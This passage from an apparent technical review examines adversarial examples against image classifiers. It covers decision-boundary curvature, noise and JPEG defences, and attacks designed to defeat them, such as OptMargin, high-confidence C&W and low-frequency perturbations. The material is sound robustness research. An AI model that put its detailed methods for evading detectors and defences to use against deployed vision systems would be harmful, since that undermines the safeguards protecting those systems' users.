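Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the most direct measurement in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018). They trained two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the nearest point on the decision boundary and computed the principal curvatures there. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, and the few that were not were skewed in the same direction on both networks.

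In an earlier version of the study, Fawzi and colleagues used this bias to tell adversarial examples from natural images. They averaged all the principal curvatures, measured relative to the network's predicted class. On LeNet, this average had one sign for 97% of the natural images and the opposite sign for 96% of adversarial examples made with DeepFool. On NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%. The paper's text and table use opposite sign conventions, but its detection algorithm shows that sideways steps near an adversarial example lead on average out of the predicted class, while those near a natural image lead further into it.

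These two results are nearly the same measurement. DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary point, so a natural image and its adversarial copy lie on opposite sides of the same piece of boundary, and the sign of the curvature changes because the predicted class has changed. The percentages show that the boundary next to a natural image usually bends around the neighbouring class, which is the direction that lets noise restore the true label. How often noise does so depends on the size of the total curvature, which cannot be determined from the sign alone.

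For ImageNet networks, computing every curvature would take too long. Fawzi and colleagues instead averaged the curvature along random directions, which gives the same mean, and measured it at the image itself rather than at the nearest boundary point. At the best threshold, their method distinguished natural images from adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier. They also predicted the original label of flagged inputs by choosing the class towards which the sideways steps led most strongly. This prediction was right for 92% of adversarial examples on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Curvature near a shallow adversarial example therefore often identifies the true class, even without noise.

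Adversarial perturbations also point disproportionately along the curved directions that many images share. On LeNet, projecting a DeepFool perturbation onto the subspace spanned by 200 of these directions preserved 0.64 of its length, compared with 0.25 for random noise. On NiN, the figure for DeepFool was 0.60.

The same study suggests that adversarial examples lie at the edge of one large region that also contains the ordinary images of the class they are pushed into, rather than in isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues took ordinary images from CaffeNet's classes and looked for paths to other images that an attack had pushed into the same class. For each of 1,000 pairs, they found a path that kept the label at every point they sampled, though it could still leave the class between those points. On average, these paths were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. The region is far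 from convex. A random mixture of two images from it kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

### Gradients and Hessians of the network's output

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for instability in the network's confidence instead of its boundary. Let g(x) be the confidence in one class, and let the defence add a perturbation ε of length δ_c. To second order,

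g(x + ε) − g(x) ≈ εᵀ∇g(x) + ½ εᵀHε ≤ δ_c M₁ + ½ δ_c² M₂

where M₁ is the length of the gradient ∇g and M₂ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Large values of M₁ and M₂ allow a small perturbation to change the confidence a lot.

One experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping those that the network classified correctly, and compared the gradients of the loss for each of the ten possible labels. For 99% of the original images, the true label had the smallest gradient. After a C&W attack with the confidence setting at zero, which requires only a wrong label, however low its confidence, the newly predicted label had the smallest gradient in only 1% of cases. As noise was added to the adversarial examples, the gradient for the wrong label grew and the gradient for the true label shrank, and the network soon classified the images correctly again. The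 eigenvalues of the Hessian were, on average, about ten times as large at the adversarial examples as at the originals.

These measurements show that the network's output changes quickly near adversarial examples, but they are weak evidence of a curved boundary. A two-class logistic classifier has a flat boundary, yet the second derivative of its loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the label. That is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5, on the boundary, as at p = 0.99. A tenfold increase could therefore arise just because adversarial examples are close to the boundary and natural images usually are not. Natural images equally close to the boundary would make a useful comparison.

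The bound also describes the worst-case perturbation, whereas the average second-order effect of random noise depends on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rather than the largest one.

### Adversarial directions as a cap on a sphere

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, modelled the surroundings of the original image. Their main purpose was to explain purification, but the model applies to any classifier. Take a correctly classified image x and all perturbations η of a fixed length ε. Liu and Wei make two assumptions. Adversarial directions are rare, so steps at right angles to the attack direction u barely change the network's output. And a step along u crosses the boundary exactly once, at a distance γ. It follows that

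x + η is misclassified if η·u > γ

The adversarial perturbations then form a cap on the sphere of radius ε, centred on the attack direction u. The cap contains every perturbation whose cosine with u is greater than γ/ε.

A random direction can be very unlikely to fall inside such a cap, even when the cap contains many directions the attacker could use. Liu and Wei show that up to (ε/γ)² mutually perpendicular directions fit inside it, as long as this number does not exceed the number of dimensions. If the attacker's distortion is ten times the distance to the boundary, 100 such directions fit. In the 3072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10, a random direction would still fall inside that cap only about once in 67 million draws.

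The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a classifier without any defence. For each image, Liu and Wei found an attack direction u with PGD and drew 100 random directions v of the same length. They rotated each random direction towards the attack by mixing the two,

η(α) ∝ αu + (1 − α)v

and rescaled the result so that its length stayed constant. As α rose from 0 to 1, they recorded the share of the 100 mixtures that the network still classified correctly. If the adversarial directions form a cap, this share should fall abruptly when the mixtures enter it. Liu and Wei defined the slope of the fall as one divided by the change in α over which accuracy drops from 75% to 25%. The mean slope was 8.9, which corresponds to a change in α of about 0.11. A small group of images had much gentler slopes, and random perturbations of the attack's length already fooled the network fairly often on these.

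Liu and Wei consider a slope of 8.9 sharp and infer that the boundary is nearly flat, but an exactly flat boundary perpendicular to u would give a slope of at least 41. The 100 mixtures would cross such a boundary at different values of α only because each random direction is slightly aligned with u by chance, and in 3072 dimensions that alignment is typically about 0.018. The measured transition is more than four times as gradual, so either PGD's direction is far from perpendicular to the boundary, or the distance to the boundary varies with the sideways direction, as it does when the boundary is curved. The experiment supports the claim that alignment with the attack largely determines whether a perturbation succeeds, but not the claim that the boundary is nearly flat.

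The difference matters because the cap model cannot explain why noise restores the correct label. The model describes a region that looks narrow from the original image but extends sideways without limit. An adversarial example inside that region would keep the wrong label in more than half of its noisy copies, as it would at any flat boundary. A noise defence depends on the deviations from this model that Liu and Wei treat as a small correction.

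### A detection test and attacks that pass it

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a test in *The Odds Are Odd* (2019) to detect adversarial examples by how the network's logits respond to noise. Logits are the scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. As Bell and colleagues describe it, the test adds small random perturbations to an input and measures the average change in the logits for the predicted class and a candidate for the original class. It then compares that change with the response of natural examples. Roth and colleagues also observed that adversarial examples often lie inside cones, outside which the network gives the image its original class. This is consistent with the idea that the wrong-class region narrows around the attacked image.

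Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran replied in the same year with *Are Odds Really Odd?*. They built adversarial examples that noise does not push back towards the true class. Noise instead moves examples made with one of their methods, "logit mimicry", towards an unrelated background class. The statistical test looks for a drift towards the true class, so an attack that removes this drift can pass it.

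An adversarial input can pass the test without being stable. If noise sends it into a background class, it may lose its label easily, and a system that only counted label changes might flag it. But it still defeats a perturbation defence, because the noisy input gets a wrong label. The pull back towards the true class is therefore easier to remove than we would expect if it were a fixed property of adversarial examples.

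### Instability and the attacker's objective

Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the instability to the optimisation that produces adversarial examples. This explanation fits attacks that minimise distortion, which stop just past the decision boundary. In their data, the unusual gradients were more common in attacks with lower distortion.

Other studies also found that adversarial examples with larger perturbations were more stable or harder to defend against. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and then by 5, their curvature test became less accurate. Cao and Gong moved adversarial examples further in the direction of the original attack, and doubling the distortion raised the highest success rate against their cube defence on MNIST to 64%. Bell and colleagues tested a variant of the Basic Iterative Method on VGG-16 that adds momentum to its steps. Its distortion was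 about 30% larger than that of the plain version, and its adversarial examples were 50% more persistent.

However, those more persistent examples were still only about an eighth as persistent as natural images. PGD and the plain Basic Iterative Method do not minimise distortion either, yet on VGG-16 their adversarial examples were a twelfth as persistent as natural images. An attack stopping too early cannot easily explain this low persistence. The bending that Fawzi and colleagues measured is also a property of the network, because the boundary nearest to a natural image bends whether or not anyone attacks that image.

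The network's boundary thus makes a shallow adversarial example unstable, and the attacker's objective determines whether the example is shallow. In these experiments, only the attacks of Hosseini and colleagues and the enlarged perturbations of Cao and Gong were designed with noise in mind. An attacker can instead require the wrong label to survive noise, which may take extra distortion. On the one-layer MNIST networks it took none, because an ordinary attack already produced adversarial examples more stable than natural images.

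## Attack strength and distance past the boundary

Researchers call an attack strong when it is allowed to change the image more, runs for more steps, or must make the model more confident in the wrong class. Only some of these push the image deeper into the wrong class's region, and extra steps can even leave it closer to the boundary.

### What determines the depth

If an image lies at distance a from the boundary and an attack moves it straight across, the attack's distortion is the distance to the boundary plus the depth:

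δ_adv = a + d

All depth costs distortion, so an attack that minimises distortion drives d towards zero.

The C&W attack shows how an attacker can change this. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, write its objective for a target class t as

minimise ‖x_adv − x‖₂² + c · max(max_{j≠t} Z_j − Z_t, −κ)

where Z_j is the logit of class j at x_adv. The second term falls as the target's logit overtakes the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, an image on the boundary already has the lowest possible penalty, so going further adds distortion and gains nothing. With a positive κ, the image has to keep moving until the lead reaches κ. If the lead grows by g logits per unit of distance, this takes a depth of κ/g.

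Sharma and Chen's untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network give a rough idea of g. As they raised κ from 10 to 30, 50 and 70, the average distortion rose from 0.27 to 0.71, 1.42 and 2.83. The first increase of 20 in κ added 0.44 to the distortion and the last added 1.41, so depth can grow faster than κ. Networks also differ in the scale of their logits, so an attack with κ = 40 may go much deeper on one network than on another.

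The effect of more steps depends on the attack. C&W uses them to reduce the distortion, which moves the image back towards the boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so allowing it more steps doesn't move the image further past the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so extra steps usually do move the image further, up to the distortion limit. Raising that limit lets PGD go further still, but makes no difference to DeepFool once the nearest boundary is within reach.

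### How a deeper attack closes the recovery window

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where the boundary curved around the wrong class, noise with σ = 0.05 almost always undid an attack at depth 0.02. But that noise shifts the boundary by only 0.19 on average, so an attacked image at depth 0.25 is still misclassified in about 88% of draws.

The lower edge of the recovery window is the noise level at which this shift equals the depth:

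σ_low = √(2d/K)

K is the sum of the boundary's curvatures, 154 in the example. σ_low rises from 0.016 at a depth of 0.02 to 0.057 at a depth of 0.25. The upper edge depends mainly on how much noise the model tolerates, which the attacker does not change. Uniform noise of about these two strengths reduced the clean accuracy of Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 classifier by one point and 23 points respectively. The example's curvature is only illustrative, but the example shows how a defence that barely reduces clean accuracy against a shallow attack can reduce it too much to be practical against a deeper one.

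Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked ResNet-50 on an ImageNet photograph, using C&W at increasing strength. They added Gaussian noise to each adversarial example and counted the predicted labels over 100 draws at each noise level. When the adversarial example was only 0.006 from the original, a relatively wide range of noise levels restored the true label. The range narrowed as the distortion grew, until no noise level worked. (If 0.006 is an ordinary L2 length, it amounts to changing about two colour values by one level out of 255, so saving the picture as an image file might have undone the weakest attack.) They also found a working range for heart-signal recordings, where perturbations with an L2 length between 0.7 and 1.6 defended successfully against C&W.

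### Nine attacks under the same noise

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, made the broadest comparison of how well attacks withstand noise. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ limit of 8/255, then added uniform noise with the same bound to the adversarial images. The table shows accuracy before and after the noise for an ordinary network and for one adversarially trained with TRADES. FAB is a refinement of DeepFool that looks for the smallest successful distortion. Square and RayS work only by querying the model.

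| Attack | Where it stops | Ordinary network | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | At the smallest distortion it can find | 0.04% → 84.37% | 53.56% → 69.33% |
| DeepFool | Just past the nearest boundary | 0.83% → 74.57% | 58.15% → 65.48% |
| RayS | At an early success | 0.04% → 79.15% | 59.69% → 71.29% |
| Square | At the first success | 0.39% → 56.41% | 59.45% → 67.79% |
| C&W | After its last step | 0% → 15.97% | 54.47% → 58.65% |
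| PGD | After its last step | 0% → 0% | 55.83% → 56.03% |
| Worst of all nine | | 0% → 0% | 53.06% → 53.02% |

On TRADES, noise cut DeepFool's success rate from 41.85% to 34.52% and Square's from 40.55% to 32.21%. It cut C&W's by 4.2 points and PGD's by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far past the boundary each attack ends. FAB and DeepFool minimise the distortion, and the two query attacks stop early to save queries, so all four end close to the boundary.

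Their C&W attack resists noise partly because it maximises the wrong class's lead within the distortion limit, whereas the version described above minimises distortion. Papers that report results "against C&W" may therefore have tested either an attack that barely crosses the boundary or one that goes fairly far past it.

The FAB results also give some evidence about the boundary's shape. If an attack stops almost exactly on a flat boundary, noise should undo it about half the time. On TRADES, FAB turned 31.4% of the test images from right to wrong, and noise recovered a net 15.8% of the test images, or about half of those errors. The same calculation gives between 45% and 53% on seven of the eight adversarially trained networks in the main comparison. On the eighth, FAB caused few errors and noise recovered almost none of them. On the ordinary network, noise recovered 89% of the errors,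 which a single flat boundary cannot produce. Adversarial training may therefore flatten the boundary as well as move it farther from the images, although a mixture of images that always recover and images that never do would give the same averages.

In the last row, which matters most to a defender, an image counts as misclassified if any of the nine attacks succeeds. By that measure, random noise gave no added protection on either network. The attackers did not have to know about the noise, because PGD's examples were already far enough past the boundary to stay misclassified despite it.

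### Raising the confidence against feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that feature squeezing cut the success rate of targeted C&W attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to below 6%. A year later, Sharma and Chen tested whether a related detector would still work if they raised κ, the attack's confidence parameter.

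The detector compares the model's output on an image with its output on squeezed versions, which have fewer colour levels or smoothed pixels. It rejects the image if the outputs differ by more than a threshold, which is set to reject at most 5% of legitimate images. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label and the detector accepts the image. Detection depends on the same instability as recovery, because the detector has little difference to measure when squeezing leaves an adversarial example's label unchanged.

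On 100 MNIST images, untargeted C&W never succeeded at κ = 10, the value used in the detector's original tests. It succeeded 15%, 64% and 87% of the time at κ = 20, 30 and 40. The average distortion rose from 1.96 at κ = 10 to 3.59 at κ = 40. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70. The attack did not take the detector into account.

Confidence and distortion do not fully determine whether an adversarial example survives a particular transformation. Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, a version of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. On MNIST, EAD at κ = 20 succeeded 80% of the time with an average L2 distortion of 2.77. C&W at κ = 30 had higher confidence and a larger distortion, 3.02, but succeeded only 64% of the time.

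### Optimising for a margin on all sides

A high κ makes the model confident in the wrong label at one point, but only indirectly causes it to misclassify the surrounding points. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) instead required the surrounding points to be misclassified too. They targeted Cao and Gong's region voting, which classifies an input by the most common label in a cube around it.

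Their attack, OptMargin, uses 20 copies of the classifier, f_i(x) = f(x + v_i). Nineteen of the offsets v_i are random, mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the last is zero. The attack then minimises

‖x_adv − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀)

where ℓ_i is the C&W penalty for copy i. He and colleagues kept κ at 0, so each copy has only just to misclassify its input. The margin comes entirely from the offsets.

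They tested the result on region voting with 100 samples per image. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is an older attack that takes one fixed-size step. The distortions below are average L2 lengths, converted from root-mean-square values.

| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy with voting | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 0 | 2.0 | 95% | 0.18 | 71% |
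| OptMargin | 4.4 | 1% | 0.25 | 5% |
| C&W, κ = 40 | 6.0 | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| FGSM | 6.1 | 16% | 1.74 | 16% |

FGSM is a crude attack that failed on 9% of the MNIST images and 18% of the CIFAR-10 images. But it damaged region voting far more than the more refined C&W attack did, because its fixed step moved most images well past the boundary.

OptMargin achieved the same result with much less extra distortion. On CIFAR-10 its distortion was only 0.07 larger than that of the shallow attack, although its offsets were 1.74 long. In the curved-boundary example, noise of that length would move the boundary by about 0.08, so an attack would need roughly that much extra depth to withstand it. The two figures agree partly by luck, since the example's curvature was arbitrary, but they show that a small increase in depth can protect an adversarial example from noise many times longer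 than that increase.

He and colleagues then measured how far they could move from each image in random directions before the label changed. From the C&W examples, which lie just past the boundary, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, at least half the directions would have led away from the boundary, so this is further evidence that it bends around the wrong class. OptMargin examples were farther from the boundary in most directions. On MNIST, their neighbouring regions also belonged to the original class less often, so noise that changed the label could still produce a wrong one.

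Adversarial examples generated by OptMargin were closer to a decision boundary than natural images. A classifier that He et al. trained on boundary distances and neighbouring classes distinguished the two with 90.4% accuracy. To defeat the defence, an attack only has to push an image far enough past the boundary to withstand the added noise, and does not have to reproduce the surroundings of a natural image.

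### Attacks built against one defence and tested on others

An attacker who suspects that a defence perturbs inputs, but doesn't know how, can prepare for a strong perturbation. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this partially adaptive approach on ResNet-18 with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of six defences, they ran C&W until its examples fooled the network behind that defence, then tested those examples against all six. The attacker adapted to only one random draw of the noise, so the noise defences kept some accuracy even against attacks built for them. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the defence named at the top of its column.

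| Defence the attacker assumed | Frequency compression | Colour depth | SVD compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 93.32% | 93.01% | 93.12% | 92.53% | 91.60% | 91.35% |
| Frequency compression | 0.20% | 80.75% | 83.05% | 81.15% | 79.65% | 78.70% |
| Colour depth | 3.85% | 0.70% | 43.60% | 47.30% | 60.45% | 62.35% |
| SVD compression | 1.99% | 47.96% | 0.77% | 46.52% | 62.87% | 65.75% |
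| Gaussian noise | 4.45% | 48.70% | 44.80% | 51.50% | 61.75% | 60.15% |
| Uniform noise | 3.45% | 30.30% | 30.60% | 30.15% | 48.05% | 51.55% |
| Laplace noise | 3.05% | 23.35% | 24.60% | 23.80% | 39.15% | 46.70% |

Adversarial images built against Laplace noise cut the accuracy of the other five defences to between 3% and 39%. Images built against any of the other defences also defeated frequency compression, but images built against frequency compression left the others near 80% accuracy. On 3,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, the Laplace attack cut the other defences to between 0.3% and 30%, while the frequency attack left them at 75% or more.

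Distance past the boundary is a plausible explanation. An image that survives strong noise must lie in a broad part of the wrong region, where it will usually survive weaker perturbations too. An image could survive the mild frequency compression in this test (30%) without that much margin.

Noise strength does not explain every row. Uniform-noise attacks transferred better than Gaussian ones even though the uniform noise was weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.023 against 0.03. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the better transfer to a higher noise level, 0.04 against 0.03, but by their definitions 0.04 is the bound of the uniform noise, while 0.03 is the Gaussian's standard deviation. The Laplace noise was the strongest of the three, with a standard deviation of 0.042. The table also omits the distortion of each attack, so it cannot show how much of the transfer comes from moving further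 and how much from moving in a better direction.

### Strong noise against deep attacks on CLIP

The difference between weak and strong noise is clearer in recent experiments on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) attacked it with ten steps of PGD on 16 datasets. Against an attack with an L∞ limit of 1/255, uniform noise four times as large raised average accuracy only from 2.70% to 3.86%. The noise did not help against an attack with a limit of 4/255.

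Xing and colleagues also measured how far noise shifted CLIP's internal representation of each image. Weak noise shifted the representations of adversarial examples less than those of clean images, an effect they call "false stability". Only strong noise shifted the adversarial representations more than the clean ones.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, followed this up with much stronger noise. They attacked a larger CLIP model with 100 steps of PGD at a limit of 4/255, which reduced its average accuracy on eight datasets from 76.1% to 0.01%. Noise bounded at 4/255 gave no effective protection. Raising the bound to 48/255 restored accuracy to 60.5%, but lowered clean accuracy to about 65.5%, by the averages they report. On a 224 by 224 image, this stronger noise is about 42 long, roughly seven times the attack's maximum length.

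The same happens in the curved-boundary example, where at depth 0.25 the wrong label persists in 99.9% of noise draws at σ = 0.04 but only 4% at σ = 0.07. An adversarial example can therefore look stable under weak noise and still be recoverable with strong noise, provided the model can classify images that noisy. CLIP could, although its accuracy fell by about 11 points. Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 classifier lost twice as much accuracy under noise with about half the standard deviation, so a much shallower attack would leave it with no noise level that both undoes the attack and preserves accuracy.

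Malik and colleagues also measured the shift in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP and found that the difference in shift between clean and adversarial images largely disappeared. This fits the evidence from FAB that such networks have flatter boundaries, although a shift in CLIP's representation does not directly measure the boundary. The attacks on the ordinary model were non-adaptive and were not optimised to survive noise with a bound of 48/255.

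### Whether deeper attacks become visible

A defender may reply that pushing an adversarial example further past the boundary requires more distortion, and that a heavily distorted image is easy to notice. Cao and Gong made this argument about high-confidence C&W attacks, suggesting that other methods could detect them.

The objection that stronger attacks visibly alter the image has some force on MNIST. In Sharma and Chen's test, C&W at κ = 40 changed the most altered pixel by 0.83 on average, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. A change that large is hard to miss on a plain background, although they describe their high-confidence examples as having minimal visual distortion. He et al. acknowledge that OptMargin's changes are visible on MNIST, though the original digit remains easy to read.

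Natural images can be distorted much more before the change becomes visible. On CIFAR-10, C&W at κ = 50 beat the detector 96% of the time with an average distortion of 1.42, or about 6.5 levels out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly. Even at κ = 70, where the attack always succeeded, the distortion was about as large as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, which a noise defence might itself add to every image. For ImageNet, Dziedzic and Krishnan say the attacks that close the recovery window remain imperceptible, but they support this with a sample picture rather than a study of human viewers. Visible distortion also protects a system only if a person or a detector inspects its inputs.

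Adversarial training greatly increases the distortion needed for high-confidence adversarial examples. On He and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, C&W at κ = 40 needed an average distortion of 8.1, compared with 0.62 on the ordinary network, and succeeded on only 73% of images. Noise of that length would be plainly visible, with a σ of about 0.15. But OptMargin needed an average distortion of only 0.89 on the same adversarially trained network, slightly more than the shallow attack's 0.83, and still reduced the accuracy of region voting from 79% to 5%.

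## The size and kind of the perturbation

Early compression defences were based on the idea that compression discards the detail that attacks add. This removal explanation implies that a defence works to the extent that it targets the attacker's changes. The rival explanation is that adversarial examples are so unstable that any disturbance of the right size will change the wrong label. Added noise is evidence against the removal explanation, because it restores correct labels without removing anything from the image.

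### How each defence acts on a small change

Colour-depth reduction erases most small changes and magnifies a few, so the average change stays the same. With 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart. If an attacker raises every pixel value by 0.015 and starting values are spread evenly, about 22% of pixels move up a whole level and the rest don't change. The average change is still 0.015, but the attack's L2 distortion roughly doubles.

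Rounding therefore adds an error of up to 0.033 in either direction, much like uniform noise within the same range, rather than filtering out the attack. Sharad and colleagues added random noise to each pixel before rounding, so that an attacker could not predict which pixels would round to a different value. This worked better than rounding alone against attackers who knew the network but not the defence.

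JPEG splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from a uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is generally larger for finer patterns. In the common table for brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. An attack that moves every pixel up or down by 4 levels typically changes the amount of each pattern by about 4. Photographs contain little of the finest pattern, and if an attack raises its amount from 5 to 9, JPEG rounds both to zero. Amounts of the coarse patterns vary widely, so rounding removes some changes and enlarges others, as it does with pixels. For example, 130 and 134 both become 128, but 134 and 138 become 128 and 144.

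JPEG reliably removes small changes only from fine detail. The JPEG defence proposed in *Shield* (2018) relies on this. The paper argues that attacks tend to add high-frequency components because they are not designed to preserve the image's normal mix of frequencies.

Noise leaves the attacker's change fully in place, since x_adv + ε and x + ε differ by exactly x_adv − x. It can restore the label only by carrying the image out of the wrong class's region. In the curved-boundary model, noise spread evenly over all D directions shifts the boundary on average by

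Δ = K δ_c² / 2D

where K is the sum of the curvatures and δ_c the defence's distortion. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise of equal length therefore produce the same average shift, which gives the size explanation a mathematical basis.

### Similar results at equal distortion

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared frequency compression, colour-depth reduction, SVD compression, uniform noise and Gaussian noise. They attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with PGD and C&W, both tuned to minimise distortion, and applied the defences only afterwards. Without a defence, accuracy was 0%. As they strengthened each defence, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking when the defence distorted the images by about the same amount in all five cases. At its best strength, each defence restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, roughly nine-tenths of the undefended networks' accuracy on clean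 images.

Earlier work concluded that the size of a perturbation matters more than its distribution. Its evidence is good for shallow attacks, which almost any perturbation can undo, but limited for deeper ones.

One result from an early study that favoured removal fits the size explanation better. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) tested JPEG on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and argued that it removes changes humans cannot perceive. But misclassification fell most steeply at quality 100, where JPEG does little more than round and discards almost no high-frequency detail, so a very small disturbance was apparently enough to stop many images from being misclassified.

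Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared the two compressors at matched distortion. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then compressed each attacked picture until the typical error reached a set size. JPEG2000 uses wavelets where JPEG uses cosine blocks, so its errors look different. The table shows accuracy after the one-step FGSM attack (limit 5/255) and the Basic Iterative Method, or BIM (limit 15/255).

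| Typical compression error, in levels of 255 | FGSM, JPEG | FGSM, JPEG2000 | BIM, JPEG | BIM, JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 22.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 36.9% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 50.2% | 49.0% | 22.9% | 16.4% |
| 14 | 49.9% | 57.7% | 45.2% | 42.9% |
| 18 | 37.9% | 51.3% | 39.3% | 46.1% |

Doubling the error from 7 to 14 levels raised accuracy against BIM by about 40 points with either compressor, while changing the compressor never changed it by more than 7 points. The choice of compressor mattered much only against FGSM at the highest distortion, where JPEG probably damaged the images themselves more. Aydemir and colleagues attribute the improvement to the suppression of high frequencies, but both compressors suppress them, so the comparison cannot separate that effect from distortion. Noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

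### The frequencies that attacks use

The removal explanation also holds only if attacks change the components that compression deletes. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that attackers mainly alter high-frequency components, and that standard models rely on these components more than robust models do.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found a weaker form of this pattern. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD spread its changes about evenly over all frequencies. These changes are high-frequency only relative to natural images, which are concentrated in the low frequencies. On an adversarially trained network, the changes had roughly the same spectrum as natural images. When they added single-frequency waves with an L2 norm of 4 to test images, the ordinary network made many errors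 at all but the lowest frequencies. They therefore expected that an attacker searching only among low frequencies would easily find adversarial examples.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) had already run such a search in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They restricted C&W to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of all components, and the attack still succeeded on every ImageNet picture, with about 1.6 times the usual L2 distortion. A version that needs only query access, and no information about which defence is in place, also got past JPEG and colour-depth reduction. Colour-depth reduction does not filter out fine detail, so such filtering alone cannot explain its earlier success. Its failure here makes sense if rounding preserves the average change across neighbouring pixels, because a smooth perturbation shifts those pixels together.

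*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) exploited the same weakness to protect personal photographs from being used to train deepfake generators. Its perturbations lie mainly in low and middle frequencies, and their structure is still visible after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50.

The frequencies that matter most also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the high frequencies of a PGD perturbation most affected the output of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while the low and middle frequencies most affected ImageNet networks. When they trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. ImageNet networks depend heavily on coarse structure, so an attacker can gain more by altering it in ImageNet images than in CIFAR-10 images.

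In Dziedzic and Krishnan's test, frequency compression restored about the same share of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, as did noise. If compression worked by removing high frequencies, it should have done much better on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for the size explanation, although the two studies used different attack settings. Even on CIFAR-10, the high frequencies are only part of the attack. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations still did considerable harm after filtering removed either their high or their low frequencies.

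Maiya and colleagues also object to treating a successful blur or JPEG defence as evidence of which frequencies attacks occupy. The converse test would remove low frequencies and check whether the attack survives, but this also destroys the information that identifies the object. If the model misclassifies the filtered image, the cause could be either the attack or the lost information.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

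A cleaner test would compare a filter with random noise on a network with nearly flat boundaries. Suppose an attack spreads its changes evenly over all frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found, and the filter keeps only the lowest quarter of the components. The filter then leaves a quarter of the attack's movement towards the boundary. If the image survives filtering, the attack would have to move it about four times the distance to the boundary to succeed. Random noise of any strength leaves the wrong label in place more than half the time at a flat boundary. If only the filter restored labels, the difference would have to come from removing part of the attack's changes.

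Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, came closest to such a test by keeping the size of the defence fixed and changing its structure. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, using FGSM with a limit of 1/255. The average probability of the original label fell from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and JPEG at quality 75 brought it back to just over 0.4. They then took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the attacked image instead:

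x′ = x_adv + P(JPEG(x_adv) − x_adv)

where P is a random permutation. The shuffled version had exactly the same length and the same set of values as the JPEG changes, but the probability of the original label fell even lower than under the attack alone.

This is the strongest evidence that the size of a perturbation isn't all that matters. It does not prove that JPEG removed the attack, because shuffling also moves errors from textured areas, where they do little harm, to smooth areas, where they may cause misclassification. Adding the shuffled changes to clean images would show how much of the drop came from this damage. The test also used a single strength, whereas Dziedzic and Krishnan compared each defence at its best strength. Noise may need more distortion than JPEG to undo the same attack but still reach a similar peak accuracy.

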